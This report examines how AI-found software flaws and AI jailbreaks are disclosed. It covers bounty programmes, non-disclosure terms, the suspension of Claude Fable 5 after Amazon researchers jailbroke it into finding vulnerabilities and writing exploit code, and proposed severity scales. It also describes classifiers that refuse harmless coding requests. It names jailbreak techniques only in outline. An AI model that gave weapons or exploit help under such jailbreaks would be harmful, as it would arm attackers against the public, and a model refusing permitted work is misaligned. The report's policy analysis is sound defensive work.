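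Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the full report, to prove what it has found without revealing it. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the report. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until Anthropic has notified the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. Project Zero reveals more at this stage by naming the vendor and product soon after each report. That puts pressure on the vendor but also tells attackers where to look, which is the kind of hint CERT/CC advises against.

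The increase in reports extends far beyond Anthropic. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that finders and vendors had disclosed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for all of 2025. At the CVE forum, maintainers complained of duplicates, false alarms and long AI-written reports in which the real problem was hard to find. The people who assign CVE numbers described growing queues while deadlines were getting shorter.

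AI can also help with the repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. This approach suits a bank with many engineers and frequent releases, but a small project may lack the tests that would show whether a fix breaks something else. Walton (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, considers thorough tests essential if AI is to write the patches.

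Patching too quickly can also cause failures. In one week of November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler cite these outages as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking systems. If hurried patches often cause failures, users will learn to delay installing them, and the patch gap will grow.

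Anthropic tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by including a suggested patch where it can and by agreeing on a pace with them before it sends many reports. The patch helps with writing the fix, but somebody still has to check it, release it and adapt it to older versions.

### Are embargoes still worth the trouble?

Some maintainers have considered giving up embargoes for flaws found with AI. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, raised the question on oss-security, a public mailing list. He reasoned that if one researcher's model found a flaw, anyone else's could too, so there might be no point in keeping it secret. He also worried that maintainers were leaking embargoed flaws by pasting them into AI services to get help with a patch. The companies that run these services may train new models on what users type, and a later user might then get the flaw from the model.

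Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered that training takes too long for this to be the main danger. The lists where open-source developers share unpublished flaws allow an embargo of at most 14 days, and training a large model takes far longer. Even 90 days is probably too short to train one. He was more concerned about AI coding tools that can read files on a developer's computer without asking.

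His argument about timing is convincing for a short embargo, but less so for a flaw that stays unfixed for years, like the one PHP's maintainers knew about, because several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

Dahlman judged the chance of rediscovery by how much a flaw cost to find. Others can easily find a flaw that turns up when somebody runs a small free model on a home computer, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing may stay hidden for longer. Cost seems a better guide than whether the finder used AI, though the head start from a more capable model doesn't last. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's tests within about five months.

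He also pointed out that abandoning embargoes would not produce patches any sooner. Maintainers would have to drop other work for each new public flaw, and the constant interruptions would slow down everything they do. He would reserve this emergency response for flaws that attackers are already using. Emily Fox of Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, also defends the old process. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process run by people who trust one another.

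### OpenAI's plan for the largest flaws

Neither a 30-day deadline nor a 14-day embargo suits a flaw like PHP's, which hundreds of organisations have to prepare for. On 21 October 2026, the day of the PHP patches, OpenAI proposed a separate process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also run advanced AI models on the patch to look for ways around it.
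2. Selected organisations get early notice. A Linux distributor might adapt the patch to older versions, and a security company might write filters that block the attack.
3. The group informs governments. For PHP, this included the White House and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps users install the patch.

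Under the plan, maintainers decide which organisations to tell early and should consider how many people each one protects or can help protect, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only as much detail as its job requires, from signs of an attack to look for in its records to a working exploit. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if word of the flaw leaks, attackers start using it or the repairs stall.

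The plan fits what computer security has learned about large flaws, but it is based mainly on the PHP case, where the embargo failed in its final days. Notifying more organisations early creates more chances for a leak, and the plan has no obvious way to stop a participant that believes attacks have begun from releasing a fix early. OpenAI has not set the embargo's length and has asked maintainers and operators for advice on it. It also notes that there may be little time if publicly available AI tools are nearly as capable as the ones that found the flaw, which is one reason developers restrict access to their strongest models.

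OpenAI also asks whether an organisation that has lost administrative access to its own servers should be allowed to use the vulnerability to get back in and patch them. It imagines a permanent service that scans the whole internet for vulnerable machines and warns the owners or installs the patch. Such a service could close the patch gap on forgotten machines, which no disclosure deadline can do. But a bad patch could break many of them at once, and whoever controlled the service would have a way into every machine it could repair.

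## Where can someone report a jailbreak, and does the software model fit?

Someone who finds a flaw in PHP can report it to the maintainers, turn to CERT/CC if they don't answer, and expect to publish the details eventually. There are fewer options for reporting a jailbreak, and they depend on the company and the kind of harm the jailbreak enables. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for certain jailbreaks, on condition that the finder keeps them secret. Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws.

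### One jailbreak, four companies

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to answer questions about biological weapons. The researcher wants all four companies to fix it, and would also like to be paid and to write about it afterwards. The table lists the main reporting routes in 2026, including one for cyberattacks, which would not suit this jailbreak.

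| Route | What the company accepts | Top payment | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks from accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's public form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | None mentioned | No terms mentioned |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing the date |
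| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks from accepted applicants | $50,000 | No, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google's product feedback | Complaints about individual answers | None | No terms mentioned |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Any problem with the model | None | No terms mentioned |

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its main bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and gives an email address for reporting them instead. Its separate biology bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, gives accepted applicants a set of harmful biological questions, free access to a copy of the newest protected model, and permission to attack it. They earn more if the model's answers are detailed and accurate, but Anthropic grades the answers and does not share its scoring guide.

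A researcher who isn't accepted into the bounty, or doesn't want to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), can still report a jailbreak for biological weapons through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave overlook this form when they write that such a person has nowhere safe to send one. Neither the form nor the bounty covers jailbreaks for chemical or nuclear weapons, so the finder would have to use a general email address.

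Reporting by email comes with few promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) commits the company to acknowledging reports of security flaws within three business days. Anthropic also welcomes jailbreak reports there but puts tests of its models outside the policy's scope, so the three-day commitment may not apply to those reports.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March but excluded jailbreaks. In July, it turned its occasional biology contests into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward. In the contest for GPT-5.5, one prompt had to get answers to all five test questions, starting from a fresh chat and without setting off moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

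Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, with payments of up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks are out of scope, although Google encourages people to report them by other means. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those means, they could either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or file a complaint that it was illegal in their country. Neither option let them explain how the jailbreak worked or guaranteed that anyone would act on the report.

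SpaceXAI also excludes problems with its models from its bounty and asks people to report them by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak this way, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and SpaceXAI may have acted without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing further can't know whether it is safe to publish.

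So the researcher in this example could earn money from two of the four companies, but would have to rely on a feedback button and an unanswered inbox to report to the other two.

### What 264 AI companies accept

Most companies that sell AI products say even less about jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 of them as they stood in August 2025. They chose the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and sorted the companies into three groups.

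| Group | Companies | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | They explain which AI flaws they accept or where to send them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | They take security reports but don't mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | They have no reporting channel (96) or refuse AI flaws (7) |

The word "restrictive" makes the industry sound more hostile than it is. Only seven companies refused reports of AI flaws outright, and many of the 96 without a reporting channel are probably young firms that haven't set one up for any kind of flaw. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may also still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy and has fixed some AI flaws.

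Even among companies that discuss AI flaws, few accept jailbreak reports. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted such reports.

Companies seem to ask whether a flaw breaks one of their ordinary security rules. If a trick makes a chatbot reveal another customer's records, the company treats it as a data leak. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions can be far more dangerous and still fall outside the policy, because it doesn't expose customer data or break into an account. Piao and colleagues compare the excluded cases to a spell-checker correcting the grammar of an abusive letter, which nobody expects the software's maker to prevent.

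The survey predates Anthropic's cyber programme and Google's new rules. Many of the 264 companies build their products on another developer's model and can't change that model. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward jailbreak reports to the model's developer or tell finders whose model they use.

### The case for copying computer security

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt coordinated disclosure. They point out that if no company will accept a report of a jailbreak, the finder may post it on social media or sell it. Anthropic has itself warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder has a reason to go to the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, as an example of what can happen when vendors make legal threats or break their promises.

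Their evidence that this is happening with jailbreaks is thinner. It is mainly comments on the forum Hacker News, where users criticised the NDA for OpenAI's biology bounty and one called the NDA "a lot to ask". Nobody has counted how many finders published a jailbreak because they had no acceptable way to report it.

A better argument is that the developer that accepts a jailbreak report also decides how serious the problem is and when to fix it. A company that advertises the strength of its safeguards has a reason to play the problem down, and it may also fear that a written record of the risk will help someone sue it. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and knows many of their staff. In his experience, developers listen, but they dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix. In computer security, a finder in this position can go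 to CERT/CC, which no vendor controls.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check each report with outside specialists and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from developers' contributions, and release figures on jailbreaks and repair times.

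The clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would like to steal and that any organisation it notified could leak. The developers would also be paying an organisation whose figures might embarrass them.

Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't copy the software model completely. After the fix, they would still let NDAs cover the full prompts and the model's harmful answers, and the finder could describe the work only at a high level. That seems right, since a blocked prompt can still help someone write one that works.

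### Google's objections

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why Google excluded jailbreaks. Google accepted that they do real harm, but argued that they usually affect only the user's own session, that it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak, and that a model may have infinitely many.

The point about the user's session applies to ordinary account security, where an attacker has to reach another person's data to harm that person, but it applies poorly to weapons, because the possible victims are outside the conversation.

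Duplicates are a problem for a company that pays only the first person to report each flaw. If two people submitted the same role-play with different characters, Google would have to decide whether to pay both. This is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a company can still read reports it doesn't pay for. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the problem by paying for jailbreaks that answer a fixed set of questions. In the GPT-5.5 contest, only the first to answer all five earned the full $25,000.

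Google's point about infinite jailbreaks is the hardest to dismiss, because if the supply never runs out, fixing one reported jailbreak may leave the model about as easy to break as before. But Rescorla's study suggested that software may have a similar problem, and vendors still accept reports of flaws. A single jailbreak can also expose a class of attacks, and FAR.AI's tests suggest that Google still had some of these classes to fix.

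OpenAI has made an argument similar to Google's. According to Piao and colleagues, it told finders that problems with its models did not suit a bug bounty because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Yet it now offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. These positions are compatible if OpenAI thinks most jailbreaks aren't worth handling individually but a few are dangerous enough to be exceptions.

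### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

An exploit for the Larkspur flaw should work every time on an unpatched copy. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same jailbreak can fail once and succeed a minute later. Five companies in the survey cited poor reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI flaws.

Suppose a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts. A developer who tries it three times has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing only failures, and may close the report as mistaken. With ten tries, the chance falls to about 3%. Checking a fix takes even more attempts. If the fix cuts the success rate to 2%, a developer who tests it 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing only failures and thinking the problem is gone. An attacker who makes 100 attempts would still have an 87% chance of at least one success.

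A finder should therefore report how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, the exact version of the model, and whether they reached it through the website or another product. For a related flaw, in which text planted by an attacker takes over a user's AI agent, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time before it accepts a report. That threshold would be too high for weapons jailbreaks, because an attacker who needs the answer only once can keep trying.

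It is also harder to tell who is affected. When several software products share a flaw, they often share code, so a vendor can check whether its product contains the faulty component. The only way to find out whether a jailbreak works on another company's model is to try it, which may break that company's terms of use. A finder may then need to notify a dozen organisations, and *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms could take a day or more.

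The developer may also deny that there is a flaw. A software vendor will rarely claim that it meant to let strangers read hotel guests' records, but a model's developer may well want the model to answer a chemistry question that the finder considers dangerous. Seven companies in the survey excluded some reports because the model was behaving as expected. The travel site Skyscanner, for instance, classed some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

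Finally, a fix for a jailbreak may not last. A software vendor can write a test that fails if an old bug returns, and run it before every release. A model's developer can retest the old prompt, but that won't show whether a new wording works on the next model. This complicates the embargo. For software, it can end when the patch comes out, but for a jailbreak, the finder and the developer first have to agree on what counts as fixed.

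### Which jailbreaks deserve advance notice?

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats only some AI flaws like software vulnerabilities. In Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- It could soon lead to concrete harm by giving malicious people meaningful uplift.
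- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce includes universal jailbreaks in this category, along with the most serious safeguard weaknesses in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw.

Most other problems with a model, such as flattering users, deceiving them or giving bad answers about mental health, count as behavioural flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these. An attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot flatters people, while parents and employers can use the information to choose a different chatbot.

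If jailbreaks have no specific fix, as Google suggests, they fail the third condition of Transluce's definition, and the case for giving Google time to fix them is weaker. Transluce avoids this result by naming universal jailbreaks as vulnerabilities anyway. If a flaw can't be fixed, as with an open-weight model, Transluce may withhold the dangerous details from the public altogether.

A company with good classifiers may need less than sixty days, while one that has yet to build them may need longer. Transluce allows more time only if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort.

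Transluce also withholds some of its attack prompts from the developer. If it handed over all of them, the developer could block those exact prompts, and Transluce could not check whether the underlying weakness was gone. It may refuse advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy or that retaliates against researchers, which gives companies a reason to treat them well.

This policy is in force, but it binds only Transluce. More evaluators may adopt similar policies, because a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum requires those who follow it to publish a disclosure policy. Transluce warns that NDAs it may sign to get special access to a model could prevent it from following its own rules.

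### What the non-disclosure agreements protect and suppress

Anthropic's NDA for the biology bounty covers several kinds of information, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others. Participants may not reveal the test questions, which is sensible because a list of the questions that matter most for a biological weapon is itself an information hazard. The model's harmful answers also need protection, since instructions for growing a pathogen remain dangerous after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them. Details of an unfixed jailbreak should stay secret for the same reason as details of an unpatched vulnerability.

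But participants also need Anthropic's consent to disclose jailbreaks it has already fixed. Read literally, this rule prevents them from saying even that a jailbreak existed or how long the fix took. That information would help an attacker very little, and outsiders need it to judge whether developers fix jailbreaks quickly. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

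Paying the finder is one answer, and a finder who accepts $35,000 or $50,000 has at least agreed to the terms. But the public bears the risk if the developer is slow to act, and it never agreed to those terms.

Anthropic's cyber programme has much looser terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without an NDA, publish it once the timing is settled and tell other affected companies. They attribute the contrast with biology to outside pressure, since the US government had just suspended access to the model and Anthropic needed to show it had a credible process. Anthropic says it opened the programme as part of an effort to agree a standard with governments and the rest of the industry, which is consistent with that explanation. The greater danger of biological answers may be another reason, but it justifies keeping the answers secret, not every repaired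 jailbreak.

The agreements do the most harm when one jailbreak works on several models. Suppose the researcher whose jailbreak affects four companies joins OpenAI's bounty, and OpenAI blocks the jailbreak in three days. The NDA for the GPT-5.5 contest covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. If the researcher signed similar terms, warning Anthropic, Google or SpaceXAI could break the agreement. Their models would stay vulnerable until someone else reported the jailbreak, and the researcher might have to stay silent even after others began to use it.

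Barton-Cooper and Gleave say only that the law here is ambiguous, so a participant might be allowed to warn the others. But few people will risk a lawsuit to send an unpaid report. Computer security avoids this problem by letting people who know about a shared flaw tell other affected vendors during the embargo.

Anthropic already asks people who find ordinary security flaws to send a separate report to each affected organisation, and it promises never to restrict such reports. It could add the same promise to its biology bounty without revealing any test questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every jailbreak NDA to include exceptions for affected developers and governments.

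The secrecy is also one-sided. Under the biology bounty's terms, Anthropic may share or publish anything participants submit, so it could warn its competitors, but participants can't require it to.

### One report for every developer

Several groups have tried to make reporting less dependent on each company's own rules. *From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 collaboration between Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far methods from computer security can reduce the risks of generative AI. It discusses disclosure programmes, which accept reports of ways around a model's safeguards, and bounty programmes, which also pay for them. Anthropic's public form resembles a disclosure programme, while Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for biology. The British work is guidance for companies and doesn't set up a channel for reporting jailbreaks.

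Also in 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It proposed a standard report for AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect honest researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it concerns.

Longpre and some of the same people then built a version of the shared system. Before designing it, they examined 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and AI incident databases (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). Only three let the finder remain anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53.

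The figure for coordination may overstate how much developers coordinate. It includes programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to fix first.

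A finder using FLARE-AI, the resulting tool, first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the authorities and accepts no report, because possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the finder fills in at least six fields, or up to about 30 to give more detail.

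The tool turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models affected. The finder can send the file to some or all of these recipients, or just download it. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing on its own servers, so it doesn't create the central collection of jailbreaks that a clearinghouse would.

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak would still have to choose carefully where to report it. The suggested recipients can include incident databases as well as developers, and some of those databases publish what they receive, so sending them a working prompt could release the jailbreak the finder wanted fixed.

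Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as sending reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. The tool is connected to CERT/CC, since two of its authors work at CERT and the team designed the reports to suit that process. But when it came out on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and they were still building connections to others. For most recipients, finders would have had to download the file and send it themselves.

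The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers use early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had found. These sessions revealed confusing terms and missing answer choices. They could not show whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future research. A better form also cannot make a company read its reports, so if SpaceXAI ignores its safety inbox, a machine-readable report sent there will go unread too.

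Developers can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member firms, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under it, Anthropic could pass on a jailbreak from its biology bounty even though the finder isn't allowed to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement more and to publish how often they do. A finder who has signed an NDA can't tell whether the other companies were warned.

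## How dangerous is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

In June 2026, a widely used AI model was offline for almost three weeks because of a dispute over how dangerous one jailbreak was. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, while the US government thought it serious enough for export controls, and they had no agreed way to measure its severity. Anthropic and others have since proposed scales for rating jailbreaks, much as security teams rate software vulnerabilities.

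### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was released to the public, so Anthropic gave it the strongest safeguards it had ever used. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

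Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, still found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. CNAS reports that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone.

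Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days, after being available for three.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

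The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. That description is about the source's credibility, and outsiders can't tell from it what the jailbreak could do. In early statements, which CNAS also quotes, Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the evidence was only verbal.

After receiving the report, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and the order blocked foreigners' access to an ability that a Chinese model already had.

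The test is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what someone could have got by using the technique for longer, since Fable 5 might eventually have found a flaw that Haiku would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not include in its account how much help it gave the weaker models. That matters because finding a flaw is much easier for a model directed to the right file than for one searching a whole program.

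Anthropic also argues that the jailbreak only reached what it calls the safety margin, the many probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique unblocked only some routine defensive work.

That description fits the vulnerability finding better than the exploit code. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to those professionals. So the jailbreak seems to have produced a kind of answer that Anthropic meant to block, even though the answer was easy to get elsewhere. The government and Anthropic could have disagreed about the severity even if they agreed on all the facts.

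The government may have lifted the controls because it accepted that the jailbreak was minor, or just because it was satisfied with the fix, so the decision does not show who was right. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding makes the suspension harder to justify, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious gap.

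### What the suspension and the fix achieved

The order withdrew the model, but Amazon's researchers and anyone who had read their report still knew the technique. The takedowns of the AACS key and the Exchange exploit were attempts to remove the secret while its target kept running. Removing the target, as the order did, works better while it lasts, because a jailbreak is useless against a model that nobody can reach.

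Only a hosted product can be switched off like this, and doing so cut off every legitimate user, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. The weaker models that could reportedly do the same things stayed online throughout.

If Fable 5 had come back unchanged, the technique would have worked again. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, credits CAISI with verifying the figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them strong.

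The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Resilient Cyber describes a refusal of this kind. When its author asked Fable 5 about jailbreaks while researching the article, the system moved him to Opus 4.8.

When Fable 5's cyber classifiers block a request, it goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request too, the fix denies an attacker very little. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was never dangerous, but it also suggests that the extra refusals users face serve mainly to restore the government's confidence.

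### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers need to rank jailbreaks because they can't prevent all of them. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't measure how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they would do. Companies make a similar assessment of software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

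Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of an equivalent scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that reported the jailbreak is also helping to decide how to grade future ones. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

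To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
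| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill a jailbreak provides, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models it requires. A jailbreak that only an expert at prompting can use could still produce an attack that few hackers could write. If most of the model's answers are wrong and only a hacking expert can pick out the good ones, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

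An assessor can raise the level above the one the sum gives, but can't lower it. They can raise it if the jailbreak produces even one very dangerous answer, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or public it is. Anthropic had just made essentially the same argument to the government. If Anthropic's test of weaker models was right, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero or close to it on capability gain. The rule is sensible, but it makes the whole rating depend on which tools the assessor counts as already available.

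### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates how the rating depends on the date by imagining that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In two versions of the example, someone uses a jailbroken model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it at the time, so the jailbreak counts as serious. In a third version, someone does the same thing today. The jailbreak drops to CJS-0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, which makes the capability gain zero.

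This is consistent with the rule against lowering a level, which seems to apply only within a single assessment. A new assessment starts from the tools available at the time.

A jailbreak's score can also fall because attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. A jailbreak in June 2026 that gave attackers everything Mythos 5 can do against a company's network would have scored very high for capability gain. But anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on such attacks, so the same jailbreak might score zero today. Anthropic may then have a good reason to fix something else first, but a government would be mistaken to read the lower score as a sign of less danger.

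The draft also counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, but it doesn't specify whether these include models that need a jailbreak of their own. If one jailbreak works on four companies' models, each company could rate the capability gain as zero by arguing that attackers can get the same help from the other three. Anthropic surely doesn't intend this, but a company that wanted a low score could point to the weakly defended rivals in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

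### How publication changes the score

Publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe on Anthropic's scale because of the discoverability axis. Suppose a researcher spends months finding a jailbreak for Fable 5 and tells only Anthropic. The jailbreak scores zero for discoverability. If the researcher then posts the prompt online, it gets the full score on that axis. The prompt and the model's answers haven't changed, but the total is higher, perhaps by enough to move the jailbreak up a level.

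On this scale, publishing a jailbreak does not raise its severity if its capability gain is zero. For any other jailbreak, a finder considering publication should look at the severity level it would have afterwards, because the level during the embargo assumes that the jailbreak stays secret.

Publishing a vulnerability that a jailbroken model found can lower the jailbreak's score on the CJS scale. Once scanners can detect the flaw, as they can with Log4Shell, an attacker gains less from the jailbreak. Attackers who read about the flaw may still exploit it on any unpatched machine, but the scale doesn't measure that risk.

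The axis also lets a developer lower a jailbreak's score by keeping the finder quiet, for example with a non-disclosure agreement, even though others could still discover the same jailbreak. The draft is unclear about how to score a jailbreak that is easy to find but that its finder keeps secret, because one part of the rule implies a full score and the other implies zero. It would be safer to ignore the promise of secrecy and ask how soon someone else is likely to find the jailbreak.

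### CNAS's axes and other scales

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the answers are | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the jailbreak works | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, within and across subjects |
| Who can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
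| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How long a task it survives | No separate axis | Depth |

The depth axis distinguishes a jailbreak that gets one answer from one that works throughout a conversation or a long agent task. A deeper jailbreak can take much more work to develop. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Fable 5 that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agent tasks. Breaking into a company network is usually a long task, so depth seems worth measuring separately.

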